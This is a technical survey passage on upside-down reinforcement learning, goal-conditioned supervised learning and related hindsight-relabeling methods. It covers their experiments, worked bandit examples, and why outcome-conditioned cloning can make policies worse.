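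UDRL won in TakeCover partly because its competitors were unstable, sometimes reaching high scores and losing them by the next test. DDPG was similarly erratic in Swimmer. In InvertedDoublePendulum, the conventional algorithms typically reached the maximum return in less than a million steps. Most UDRL runs eventually reached it too, but some ran out of time and one got stuck at the start.

The group then withheld all rewards until the last step of each episode. The conventional algorithms became unstable, slowed down badly or failed. The researchers repeated the search for settings in LunarLander, but the only competitor to do well there was a version of A2C, and only with a few of the settings they tried. UDRL kept much of its performance without modification and improved in InvertedDoublePendulum. This is probably because UDRL labels an early action directly with the return at the end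 of the episode, so the timing of rewards matters little, while bootstrapping has to pass the final reward back through all the steps in between. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that other standard techniques might also have worked.

They also checked whether a trained agent follows its commands or has just learned one good policy. They gave a LunarLander agent a range of desired returns and averaged the returns from 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained return was about 0.98, even though most of the later training had used episodes with returns near the maximum.

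This figure comes from one agent, and others followed their commands less closely. Two agents trained with delayed rewards differed only in the random seed. One followed its commands closely, while the other earned a return above 200 for most commands and less only when the command was very low. An agent can evidently score well on a benchmark without having learned to follow most of its commands. In TakeCover, agents can hardly follow commands precisely, because the monsters appear and shoot at random. Higher commands there mostly made the results more variable.

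### Making the command count

The obvious way to give a network a command is to append its two numbers to the state. This worked in some experiments, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers found such networks extremely difficult to train reliably. Early in training, when the episodes are all alike, a network can predict the actions quite well from the state alone, so it can learn to give the command almost no weight.

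The remedy was to have the command multiply something. In an ordinary first layer, the command only adds a fixed amount to a weighted sum of the state's features. Srivastava and colleagues used two alternatives. A *gated* layer computes

y = f(Vo + q) · σ(Uc + p)

where o is the observation, c is the command, and the other letters are learned weights, apart from f and σ, which are fixed functions. Since σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, the command can turn each feature of the observation up or down. A *bilinear* layer goes further and computes the weights themselves from the command, so that a different command in effect produces a different first layer. The search for settings chose bilinear layers for LunarLander with its usual rewards and gated ones for the two continuous tasks. (For TakeCover, the group used only bilinear layers, at the end of the network.)

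Kumar and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. They got substantially better results by multiplying an encoding of the target return into every intermediate layer than by appending it to the state. The agreement between the two groups suggests that the difficulty lies in the task, where the right action depends on the command but the training data often makes the command look irrelevant.

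### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar's algorithm, *reward-conditioned policies*, uses much the same loop as UDRL. Its buffer discards the oldest data instead of the worst, so the algorithm has to rely mainly on the choice of targets to move toward high returns. The paper derives that choice from the standard problem of maximizing a policy's expected return while limiting how far its trajectories can differ from the old policy's. The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(Z/β), where Z is the trajectory's return and β controls how strongly to favor high returns, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

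All trajectories with the same return get the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another do not change. For any given Z, the policy can therefore just imitate the old trajectories that had that return. Only the distribution of targets has to shift:

p_new(Z) ∝ p_old(Z) · exp(Z/β)

Suppose the old policy produced returns of 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and β is 1. The factors are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the agent should now aim for 0 in 9 percent of episodes, for 1 in 24 percent and for 2 in 67 percent. If it hits its targets, its average return rises from 1 to about 1.6. In practice, Kumar and colleagues draw the targets from a normal distribution that they keep moving toward the highest returns in the buffer. The derivation provides a rationale for UDRL's optimistic commands, which previously had none, but it assumes that the agent can reproduce any past return, which isn't true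 of returns that depended on luck.

The two algorithms also treat the target differently during an episode. UDRL subtracts rewards from the target as they come in, while the return-based version of Kumar's algorithm keeps the initial target throughout. Srivastava and colleagues object that a fixed target doesn't match the training data. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps, a state near step 90 always has a label of about 10 in training, but the agent reaches it with a target of 100 when acting.

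A second version of Kumar's algorithm labels each action with its *advantage*, which is the return that followed the action minus the average return expected from that state. An action followed by a return of 60 in a state with an expected return of 50 gets the label +10. This distinguishes a good action from a good state, and it worked better than using the return as the label. However, it requires a separate value function, trained partly by bootstrapping, so it reintroduces some of the techniques that the approach was meant to avoid.

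### Schmidhuber's proposal for random environments

The algorithm described so far trains on observed returns. In a random environment, this can make a bad action look good. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines. Machine A pays 10 on one pull in ten and otherwise nothing, while machine B always pays 4. Only A has ever paid 10, so an agent with the command "10 in one step" always plays A and earns 1 per pull on average.

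Schmidhuber's report includes a separate algorithm for such cases, which labels actions with expected rewards. For each state and action, it keeps a running estimate of the average reward and uses that instead of the reward the agent received. Every pull of A is then labeled 1, whether or not it produced a reward, and every pull of B is labeled 4. The highest return in the data is now 4, and a command for that return leads the agent to pull B.

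If chance also affects the next state, an average of immediate rewards isn't enough. Schmidhuber then uses dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. He acknowledges that this adopts central parts of conventional reinforcement learning. The method solves the problem by reintroducing value estimates, but uses them as commands instead of maximizing them.

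Schmidhuber also suggests adding the current time step to the input, or using a recurrent network, whose memory can take in the agent's whole history. The network could then associate a lucky payout with the time it occurred rather than with the machine. This would keep the method purely supervised, but the network would have to learn which past moments resemble the present one, and as he acknowledges, everything depends on how well it generalizes.

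Srivastava's group used neither proposal. They assumed that the agent could usually repeat a return it had achieved before, and argued that in mildly random environments it can recover from bad luck because it sees the state it has landed in. They left the theory of the general case open. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) later took it up, and cites a 2022 result that UDRL can diverge in stochastic environments.

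### "More than" and other commands

A command can be any condition that the algorithm can check against a past trajectory. Schmidhuber's examples include getting a certain reward while visiting a particular state at least three times but no more than five. He also proposes a command to get more than a given return. A segment with a return of 8 is an example of getting more than 4, 6 and 7, so the algorithm can train on it with each of those labels.

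Ashley and colleagues tested commands for less than, exactly or more than a given return. Their first environment was a machine with six arms, where arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 2 gives 2, and so on. After training, the agent pulled the matching arm when the command specified an exact return. For "less than", it mostly chose the arm just below the limit, and for "more than" it chose arm 6, so it tended to pick the highest return the command allowed.

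In CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the pattern was nearly the opposite. "More than" commands produced returns only slightly above the stated number, and "less than" commands produced returns far below it. The researchers suspect the buffers explain the difference. The first agent's buffer held only 100 episodes and filled with high returns, while the CartPole agent kept every episode, including its early failures. If they are right, when a command allows several outcomes, the training data determines which one the agent produces.

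The most unusual command Schmidhuber proposes is a video, used to teach a robot by demonstration. The robot first makes arbitrary movements while a person imitates them on camera. It then learns to map the video to the movements it made. After it has learned enough such pairs, the person demonstrates something new, and the robot has to generalize. This is hindsight relabeling with a human supplying the label, but Schmidhuber reports no experiments with it.

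### Later versions

Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues (2022), in *All You Need Is Supervised Learning*, showed that several kinds of learning are special cases of UDRL with different commands. With no command at all, it is behavioral cloning. With a desired return but no horizon, it amounts to reward-conditioned policies, and adding a goal gives goal-conditioned learning. They trained agents with one architecture and one group of settings on five versions of CartPole, using 20 random seeds for each:

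- ordinary UDRL, with the agent collecting its own data
- imitation of five perfect episodes, with no information about rewards
- offline learning from the 1,000 worst episodes of an earlier agent
- moving the cart to a position that changes from episode to episode
- meta-learning, in which the physical properties of the cart and pole change between episodes and the agent has to adapt

The agents learned in all five settings, but CartPole is an easy task, and the researchers concede that specialized algorithms may do better. Return commands have since been used mainly for offline learning, especially in Decision Transformers. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents the approach as a way to learn from imperfect demonstrations.

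The behavior function doesn't have to be a neural network. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues, 2024) compared a network with five other learning methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Each method had 500 episodes of training and five runs per task.

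| Method | CartPole (maximum 200) | Acrobot (higher is better) | LunarLander (solved at 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 199.9 | −75 | −157 |
| Random forest | 188.3 | −100 | −55 |
| XGBoost | 199.3 | −100 | −77 |

In Acrobot, the agent has to swing up a two-link arm and loses a point for every step it takes. Trees were a reasonable substitute for the network in the two easier tasks. In LunarLander, the random forest did best, but no method came close to landing reliably. Given a command for a return of 57, the forest got −55. Trees also make it easier to see which inputs matter. The forest relied most on how fast the pole was tipping in CartPole, and on the spacecraft's height in LunarLander. This helps somewhat in understanding an agent, but it is far from explaining why the agent chose a particular action.

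*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) applies the inversion to whole policies. A generator network takes a desired return as its command and outputs all the weights of a second network, which then controls the agent. After an episode, the algorithm stores those weights with the return they earned and trains the generator to reproduce them when given that return as the command. To keep high-return policies from dominating the training data, it sorts the stored policies into buckets by return and sets separately how often to draw from each. The researchers found these buckets crucial for stable training.

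In 20 runs per task, the method matched a more complicated predecessor called GoGePo on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with an average return of 2,070. It earned slightly less on Swimmer, 300 versus 320, and was slower to balance a pendulum. The generator also produced policies with low and medium returns on command. In principle, it can fail in the same way as the agent in front of the obstacle, because the average of two policies that both earn 300 may earn nothing. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this happen, perhaps because the generator's initial weights make it tend to produce similar policies.

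## Goal-conditioned supervised learning

A UDRL agent needs a way to move its commands toward higher returns. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) does not, because its commands are goal states and whoever runs the agent chooses the goal. GCSL trains a single network on every trajectory the agent has produced, without a value function or a hand-designed reward.

### A thousand examples from fifty steps

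The network represents a policy π(a | s, g, h), the probability of taking action a in state s when the agent has to be at goal g in h time steps. Ghosh and colleagues train it by repeating four steps.

1. The algorithm draws a goal from the range of goals the agent should master, and the agent acts for T steps with that goal as its command.
2. The algorithm records the states and actions, whether or not the agent reached the goal.
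3. It pairs every state with every later state. A state sₜ and the state sₜ₊ₕ that followed h steps later make an example with sₜ as the state, sₜ₊ₕ as the goal, h as the horizon and the recorded action aₜ as the correct answer.
4. It fits the policy to all the examples so far by *maximum likelihood*, which means adjusting the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximizes the average of log π(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ, h).

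Each episode in the paper lasts 50 steps. Its 50 states form 50 · 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair gives one example. (The count of 21 for the grid robot's six moves included the state after the last action. Including it here would add another 50.) The program stores whole trajectories rather than a list of all the examples. For each training example, it picks a trajectory, a starting point and a later state at random.

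UDRL drops the worst episodes from its buffer, but GCSL has no worst episodes, because even a clumsy trajectory from early in training is a valid record of how to reach the states it visited.

### Being at the goal at the last step

This reasoning depends on what counts as success. GCSL aims to maximize

J(π) = the average, over goals g, of P(s_T = g)

which is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the episode ends. How it got there doesn't matter. With six moves and B as the goal, the grid robot succeeds if it arrives on the sixth move. It also succeeds if it arrives on the fourth, steps away and comes back. If it passes through B on the fourth move and ends up elsewhere, it fails.

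By this measure, the robot's failed trip to A was a perfect trip to B, because it ended at B and no other route could score higher. Ghosh's group can therefore treat a poor agent's actions as expert actions for a different goal, at least in a deterministic environment.

The argument fails if the aim is to arrive as soon as possible. B is only four moves from the start, so a robot that copies the six-move trip learns a route two moves too long. Relabeling can make any trajectory count as reaching its goal, but it can't shorten the route. HER doesn't have this problem because it learns Q-values, which it can use to compare routes.

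Ghosh and colleagues also argue that last-step success is a good objective in itself, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer a risky short path to a safe long one. An agent that maximized J would avoid the icy shortcut in the HER example if it had six moves to spare. But an agent trained by cloning relabeled data from the ice would still copy the lucky slides, so in random environments the algorithm may fail to maximize J.

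The horizon input lets the policy distinguish a detour from a direct route, but Ghosh and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments because the policy performed well without it. Without the horizon, the policy has to blend the two kinds of route and could in theory wander. In practice, the agents took fairly direct routes, even when they received the horizon. The researchers suspect that sharing weights across all horizons makes it hard for the network to produce very different behavior at each one. The paper also proves two theorems about the procedure, but much of the support for GCSL is experimental.

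### The experiments on five simulated tasks

The group compared GCSL with two conventional algorithms, using five random seeds for each. The first, TD3-HER, combines hindsight relabeling with TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The second, PPO, can't use relabeled goals because it is on-policy, so the group rewarded it whenever the agent was within a set distance of the goal.

| Task | What the agent has to do | GCSL's result |
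|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | Steer a point through four connected rooms | At least level with the better competitor |
| Pushing | Push a block to a position with a robot arm | Far ahead of both |
| Lunar Lander | Bring a spacecraft to a chosen spot in the landing zone | Slightly ahead of both |
| Door opening | Open a cabinet door to a given angle | Slightly behind PPO |
| Claw | Turn a valve with a nine-jointed claw | Far ahead of both |

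The experiments measured the distance to the goal at the last step. This suits GCSL, which trains for exactly that, while TD3-HER learns to arrive as early as possible. GCSL also chose from a grid of discrete actions, unlike TD3-HER. To check whether this explained GCSL's lead, the researchers gave TD3-HER discrete actions too, but this helped only on the door task.

GCSL's results varied less than TD3-HER's across nine combinations of network size and training update frequency, with three values of each. This supports the claim that imitation is easier to tune, though only for these two settings. GCSL also has fewer settings to tune because it needs no discount factor or second network to estimate values.

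Further runs removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

- When the data came from random actions throughout, instead of from the improving policy, the agent learned much more slowly.
- When the agent trained only on its latest 10,000 transitions, it still improved, but more slowly than with all its past data.
- When the algorithm paired only states at most three steps apart, performance fell. This leaves 144 of the 1,225 pairs, and none of them concerns a distant goal.
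- When the policy received the horizon, it learned Lunar Lander faster but did worse at pushing, where the group found that it explored less effectively.

Demonstrations are easy to add to GCSL because it trains on them like any other trajectory. For the pushing task, Ghosh and colleagues added 200 expert trajectories to the data before training, and the agent improved faster than it had from scratch. TD3-HER needed more preparation. Before starting the algorithm, they cloned the expert, collected 200 random trajectories and trained a value function on both the expert and random trajectories. Even so, the agent hardly improved on the cloned policy. They attribute this to the value function, which tends to be unstable and too optimistic when it learns from demonstrations.

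### Weak exploration and discarded failures

GCSL has no good way to explore new states, as its inventors admit. They write that it relies mainly on randomness in the policy, but in their experiments the agent acted at random only for the first 10,000 steps and then always took the action it rated most probable. If the grid robot has never been in the northeast corner, no training example has a goal there, so reaching it depends on the network generalizing from trips to nearby squares. Ghosh and colleagues suggest giving more weight to trajectories that reach unfamiliar states, but they did not try it.

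GCSL also discards evidence that an attempt failed. After the trip that ended at B, the data contains six good moves toward B and no record that they failed to reach A. HER keeps that information because it also stores the moves with their original goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) treats this as the central limitation of GCSL and proposes a variant that adds negative feedback, so the agent also learns what its actions failed to achieve.

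### Learning from human play

The exploration problem largely disappears if a person does the exploring. Nine months before GCSL, *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) applied nearly the same training step to recordings of a person playing with a simulated robot. The person used virtual-reality controls to move the robot's arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. They had no assigned task and did whatever seemed interesting, for up to seven hours in total.

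Play-GCBC, the simpler of the group's two methods, cuts random windows from the recording, treats the last observation in each window as the goal and trains a policy to predict the actions that led there. Unlike GCSL, it doesn't collect new data or repeat the process.

Human play makes the problem of conflicting actions worse, because people reach the same goal from the same start in different ways. For example, a person can get a ball into a cup by placing, tossing or bouncing it. A policy that averages these actions may not do any of them properly, just as an agent that averages two open paths steers into the obstacle between them.

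The group's other method, Play-LMP, has the policy follow one plan at a time. A *plan* here is a short list of numbers that the system learns by itself, and three networks work together during training:

- A recognition network receives the whole window and encodes the behavior in it as a plan.
- A proposal network receives only the first and last states and outputs a distribution over plans that might connect them.
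- The policy receives the current state, the goal and the recognized plan, and predicts the recorded actions.

The training loss is L = L_action + β · KL. The first term is large when the policy gives the recorded actions a low probability. The second measures how far the proposed distribution is from the recognized one, and β sets its weight. When the agent acts, it has no recording to recognize, so it samples a plan from the proposal network and follows it for 32 steps, about a second, before sampling another.

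Lynch and colleagues tested Play-LMP on 18 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a block on a shelf. For comparison, they used behavioral cloning to train a separate policy for each task on 100 expert demonstrations, about 90 minutes of data in total. The single Play-LMP policy succeeded 85.5 percent of the time, and the task-specific policies 70.3 percent. With only 30 minutes of play data, a third as much, Play-LMP roughly matched the task-specific policies at 71.8 percent. All of these agents received the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. Play-LMP also consistently outperformed Play-GCBC, so the plans were useful.

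Part of the advantage came from the data. In the same amount of time, play covered 4.2 times as many object configurations as the demonstrations and 14.4 times as many as random actions. It also included mistakes and recoveries, such as dropping the block and picking it up again, which an expert demonstration would leave out. With this wider coverage, a cloned policy encounters fewer unfamiliar states. Agents trained on play coped better when the researchers changed the arm's starting position. One of them closed the sliding door on its third attempt, without having been programmed to retry.

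The tests all took place at the desk where the person had played, so they don't show whether the method works in other rooms or with new objects. A goal state also can't express a request like "open the drawer slowly". The method assumes that the person played with everything about equally. *PLATO* (2022) also objects that random windows give equal importance to all movements, including many that matter little for the result. It instead organizes the recording around the robot's interactions with objects.

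Human data and the agent's own data can be combined. In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), a robot first learns to imitate human play, then generates more play of its own, and training on both gives substantially better control than training on human play alone. The conflict between different ways of reaching a goal is still a concern in robotics, and *DreamFormer* (2026) discusses latent plans as a response.

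### Weighted GCSL

Plain cloning treats a roundabout route and a direct one as equally good examples. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Goal-conditioned Supervised Learning and Its Connection to Offline RL*, showed the cost with a point that has to move to a target. They trained GCSL on a fixed set of random movements, and the point took visible detours. Their remedy, weighted GCSL, keeps the relabeling and cloning but multiplies each example's contribution by a weight:

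w = γʰ · exp(A) · ε(A)

The factor γʰ is the discount factor raised to the number of steps between the action and the relabeled goal, so slower arrivals count for less. As in reward-conditioned policies, A is the action's advantage over the average expected from the same state, but here it is measured for the relabeled goal. The algorithm caps exp(A) at 10 to keep a few examples from dominating. The last factor, ε(A), is 1 for actions with an advantage above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. The threshold rises during training until ε(A) is 1 for only the top 20 percent of actions. This pushes the policy toward the best of several conflicting routes rather than their average.

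At the end of training, an action with an advantage of 1 might be above the threshold while one with an advantage of −1 is below it. If both are equally far from the goal, the first gets e / (0.05 · e⁻¹), or about 150, times the weight of the second. Plain GCSL would weight them equally.

To calculate A, the algorithm trains a value function by bootstrapping on relabeled data, as HER does. HER trains its policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value, but when the dataset is fixed, that action may not appear in it, and its estimated value is then unreliable. The weighted method uses the values only to decide how strongly to imitate each recorded action, so such errors do less damage.

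Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ten simulated tasks. Each task had an "expert" dataset from a noisy HER-trained agent and a dataset of random actions. The agent received a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, so reaching it sooner gave a higher return, up to a maximum of 50 per episode. The table gives average returns over five seeds for three of the tasks.

| Task and data | Cloning without relabeling | GCSL | Weighted GCSL | HER |
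|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point, expert | 39.4 | 39.3 | 44.4 | 24.7 |
| Moving a point, random | 1.4 | 30.8 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Pushing a box, expert | 31.6 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 31.5 |
| Pushing a box, random | 3.1 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Positioning five fingertips, expert | 0.1 | 0.6 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Positioning five fingertips, random | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

Weighted GCSL beat plain GCSL on all 20 datasets, though HER was slightly better on a few of the easy ones. Relabeling mattered mostly for random data, because expert trajectories usually reach their intended goals and gain little from new ones. Plain GCSL performed fairly consistently across tasks when measured by final distance to the goal instead of return, as one would expect of a method that trains agents to reach the goal but not to reach it quickly.

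The comparison may somewhat understate how well GCSL performs. Ghosh's agents gave a separate probability to each discrete action, so they could represent two conflicting routes at once. Yang's version predicts a single continuous action by minimizing squared error, which averages the routes. That choice could explain some of the gap, perhaps a good deal of it on the hand task. Yang's version also trains on a fixed dataset, without repeatedly collecting new data, which Ghosh's group had found very important.

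Each of the three factors improved on plain GCSL when added alone. The two that depend on the value function helped more than the discount, which Yang and colleagues left out for the four hardest tasks with random data because it slightly hurt performance there. Training took only a little longer than for GCSL. Yang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the weighted policy is never worse than the one implied by the relabeled data. The proof uses advantages calculated for that implied policy, but in practice they calculate them for the policy being trained because this worked better. When the agents collected their own data, a version without the threshold learned faster than GCSL and succeeded more often on most of the six easier tasks.

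## What imitating relabeled experience optimizes

Weighted GCSL trains a value function so that it can favor good actions. Plain cloning doesn't train one, but the probabilities it learns still depend on Q-values. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives this relation and uses it to explain why OCBC can make an agent worse. Eysenbach had also worked on GCSL, so the criticism came from within the field.

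### The learned probability of an action

Suppose an agent has left a square 100 times. It went north 90 times and reached a goal G on 18 of those trips, or 20 percent. It went east 10 times and reached G on 8, or 80 percent. Relabeling puts the label G on the 26 trips that reached it, 18 of which began with a move north. A policy that clones these trips goes north with probability 18/26, or 69 percent, when the command is G.

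Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let β(a | s) be the behavior policy, and let p(e | s, a) be the probability that outcome e follows when the agent takes action a in state s. With unlimited data and a network that fits it exactly, OCBC learns

π(a | s, e) = β(a | s) · p(e | s, a) / p(e | s)

The denominator, the overall probability of e from s, is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, north gets 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18 and east gets 0.1 · 0.8 = 0.08, both divided by 0.26.

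The factor p(e | s, a) is a Q-value. With a fixed horizon, it is the expected return when the reward is 1 for being at the goal on the last step and 0 otherwise. Eysenbach's group analyzes a version without a fixed horizon, which picks the relabeled outcome from a random later step, favoring nearer ones. The probability then equals the expected discounted return for a reward of 1 − γ on every step at which the outcome holds.

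So the learner reweights the actions in the data by how often they lead to the outcome, rather than picking the best one. A maximizer would always go east and reach G 80 percent of the time, while the cloned policy reaches it 38 percent of the time, up from 26 percent in the data. A common mediocre action can outweigh a rare excellent one, and an action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero however good it is. After one round of cloning, the policy is certain to choose the right action only if the wrong ones never lead to the outcome.

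These Q-values are also calculated as if the agent, after its first action, continues to act as it did in the data. Suppose an agent can reach G by going through a door and turning left, but in the data it almost always turned right after the door because it was heading somewhere else. Going through the door then has a low Q-value for G, so an agent commanded to reach G will seldom do it.

### Averaging and improvement

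Reweighting by Q-values does improve on the behavior policy. If Q stands for the Q-value of an action drawn from β, the average after reweighting is

E[Q²] / E[Q] = E[Q] + Var(Q) / E[Q]

In the example this is 0.26 + 0.0324/0.26, or about 0.385. A variance is never negative, so the change is never a loss, and is zero only if all the actions in the data are equally good. A standard policy improvement theorem extends the result from one action to whole trajectories.

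The catch is that β isn't the agent's policy for G. The agent collected its data under many commands, and relabeling discards them, so β is a mixture of its policies for all the goals. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore split each round of OCBC into two steps:

1. The *averaging step* forms the mixture. β(a | s) is the average of the old policies π_old(a | s, e), each weighted by the share of visits to s on which e was the command.
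2. The *improvement step* reweights the mixture for each outcome. π_new(a | s, e) is proportional to β(a | s) · Q(s, a, e).

The guarantee covers only the second step. The new policy for G reaches G at least as often as the mixture does, but this is a weak guarantee because the mixture includes attempts to reach other goals. Eysenbach and colleagues call this an apples-to-oranges comparison. Nothing guarantees that the new policy for G is better than the old policy for G, which is what a user cares about.

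Averaging is harmful when different goals call for different actions in the same state. Wide ranges of goals and starting states make this more likely, and so does randomness in the environment. If two goals take the agent through different states, the mixture in each state contains only one of the policies, so averaging has no effect. If they call for similar actions, pooling the data can make the estimates less noisy.

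*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) derives the same two factors for UDRL and GCSL, an "average" policy and an "average" Q-value. In UDRL the average is over horizons as well as goals. They point out that the averaged policy is the same for every goal, so only the Q-values distinguish between goals. Noise makes the Q-values of different actions more similar, and in their noisy two-state example a single round makes an optimal policy suboptimal.

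### A policy that gets worse every round

Eysenbach's group demonstrated the problem on a *bandit*, an environment with a single state in which each episode lasts one action. Their example had three tasks and three actions. The version below, which isn't from their paper, has two of each to keep the arithmetic short.

Only action A can solve task 1. Action A solves task 2 with probability 0.3, and action B solves it with probability 0.4. The agent receives each task as its command half the time. It starts with the optimal policy for each task, always choosing A for task 1 and B for task 2, so its success rate on task 2 is 0.40.

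In the first round, half the data comes from A and half from B. For task 2, A gets a weight of 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 and B gets 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.20, so the new probability of B is 0.20/0.35 ≈ 0.57. The policy for task 1 still always chooses A, because B never solves that task, so B makes up only 0.57/2 ≈ 0.29 of the data in the second round.

| Round | Share of B in the mixture | Mixture's success on task 2 | New probability of B for task 2 | New success on task 2 |
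|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.57 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.329 | 0.35 | 0.335 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.317 | 0.22 | 0.322 |

If b is the old probability of B, the new one is 4b/(6 + b). This is always smaller than b, so the probability of B shrinks toward 0 and the success rate falls toward 0.30. The new policy beats the mixture in every round, as the theorem guarantees, yet after two rounds the agent does worse on task 2 than it would by tossing a coin. These are exact probabilities, so more data or a larger network would not help.

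Whether the agent keeps playing B depends on how much better B is than A and how often the agent receives task 2. If it receives both tasks equally often, it keeps playing B only if B is more than twice as good as A. If A's success rate is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, task 2 must make up more than three quarters of the commands. Even when task 2 makes up 90 percent of them, the agent settles on playing B only two thirds of the time for that task.

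In the original three-task bandit, repeated OCBC found the optimal policy for one task but did worse on the other two than it had at the start. The researchers then tried a small grid with two goals, commanding one nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a near-optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because the mixture consisted mostly of moves toward the common goal.

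These results qualify some earlier claims. Ghosh's group found that GCSL needs repeated rounds of data collection to perform well. Eysenbach and colleagues, in their 2020 post, called repeated relabeling and imitation "a convergent procedure for learning policies from scratch". GCSL does maximize a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, but *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* notes that the guarantees on how close this bound is to the true probability are limited.

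GCSL as published probably softens this effect in two ways. It keeps all its old data, so the mixture changes more slowly than in the table. Its agents also take the most probable action instead of sampling. In the two-task bandit, such an agent would keep playing B for task 2, since B still has the higher probability, 0.57. But if task 2 makes up less than three sevenths of the commands, A becomes more probable in the first round and the agent stops playing B altogether.

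### Commanding a single outcome

The averaging step has no effect if the agent always receives the same command, because the mixture is then its current policy. Each round then multiplies that policy by its own Q-values.

This is an older algorithm called *reward-weighted regression*, which Peters and Schaal introduced in 2007, building on work by Dayan and Hinton. It uses no commands. The agent collects trajectories with its current policy and then clones its own actions, giving each one a weight equal to the return that followed. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that the exact result of one round is

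π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

where V(s) is the average Q-value of the old policy's actions in s. This is the Bayes formula again, with an expected return in place of the probability of an outcome.

Eysenbach and colleagues make the match exact. They take any task with rewards between 0 and 1 and label each state "success" with a probability equal to its reward, and "failure" otherwise, so a state with a reward of 0.7 gets the success label 70 percent of the time. The probability that a success label follows an action is then the action's Q-value. If the agent collects all its data under the command "success", OCBC minimizes the same loss for this command as reward-weighted regression. OCBC also trains a policy for the command "failure", but the agent never uses it.

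If the agent that mostly went north is now given only the command G, and north and east still succeed 20 and 80 percent of the time, each round multiplies the odds of going east by four. Over four rounds, the probability of going east rises from 10 percent to 31, 64, 88 and 97 percent, and the success rate climbs from 26 percent toward 80. Repeated reweighting converges to the policy a maximizer would choose, although no single round picks the best action.

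The 2021 proof covers environments with continuous states and actions as well as finite ones. It shows that expected return never falls in any state from one round to the next, and that the policy approaches an optimal one. The remaining gap to the optimum shrinks at least geometrically in finite environments, but convergence can be slower with continuous actions. The proof holds only if every action starts with a positive probability, all rewards are positive, and the algorithm computes each update exactly, without a neural network's approximation errors. A designer who knows the lowest possible reward can make all rewards positive by adding a constant. Many versions of the algorithm pass rewards through an exponential function instead, but Štrupl's group shows that such nonlinear transformations can change which policy is optimal.

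The 2020 post also explains the continued rise in return by treating reinforcement learning as a search for both good data and a good policy. Shifting the data toward high returns and cloning the result both raise the same lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return, so alternating between them is a form of *expectation maximization*, a standard statistical method. OCBC with many commands does not fit this pattern because some of the data for one goal comes from policies for other goals.

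In theory, OCBC is therefore safe for anyone who cares about only one outcome, provided they collect all new data under the command for that outcome. The resulting policy maximizes the chance of that outcome but has no guarantee for any other command. UDRL comes fairly close to this case because it commands only returns near the top of its buffer. GCSL is much further from it because it is meant to reach many goals.

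*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) applies a similar schedule to robots. The algorithm sorts demonstrations into bins by quality and trains a policy that takes the bin as its command. In each round, the robot receives only the command for the highest bin. The algorithm adds the successful attempts to the dataset, sorts everything into new bins and retrains the policy, because "highest bin" now means better behavior than before. Some attempts under this command were better than the best demonstrations. The policy still does some averaging because the old demonstrations stay in the data, but the new attempts all aim for the highest quality.

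A designer also has to decide which outcomes count as successes. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a row of squares, where an agent had to learn to move far left or far right. They first counted every square as a success for one direction or the other. Then they counted only the outermost squares and labeled the rest as failures, which in effect discards those examples. The stricter labels remove misleading examples but leave fewer to learn from, so they gave worse policies when data was scarce and better ones when it was plentiful.

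### Dividing out the mixture

For agents that have to serve several goals, Eysenbach's group proposes *normalized OCBC*, which trains two policies on the same data. One is the usual π(a | s, e). The other, π_N(a | s), clones the actions without any outcome as input, so it learns the mixture. By the Bayes formula, their ratio is proportional to the Q-value. The algorithm applies this ratio to the previous policy for the same command:

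π_new(a | s, e) ∝ π_old(a | s, e) · π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

In the first round of the two-task bandit, the ratio for task 2 is 1.14 for B (0.571/0.5) and 0.86 for A (0.429/0.5). The old policy for task 2 always played B, so the new one does too. If the agent instead starts by playing A and B equally often for task 2, normalized OCBC raises the probability of B to 0.57, 0.64 and 0.70 over three rounds. Plain OCBC would lower it to 0.31 in the first round.

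The agent draws several candidate actions from its old policy and chooses among them with probabilities proportional to the ratio, so it doesn't need an explicit value function. An earlier planning method, GLAMOR, used a similar ratio.

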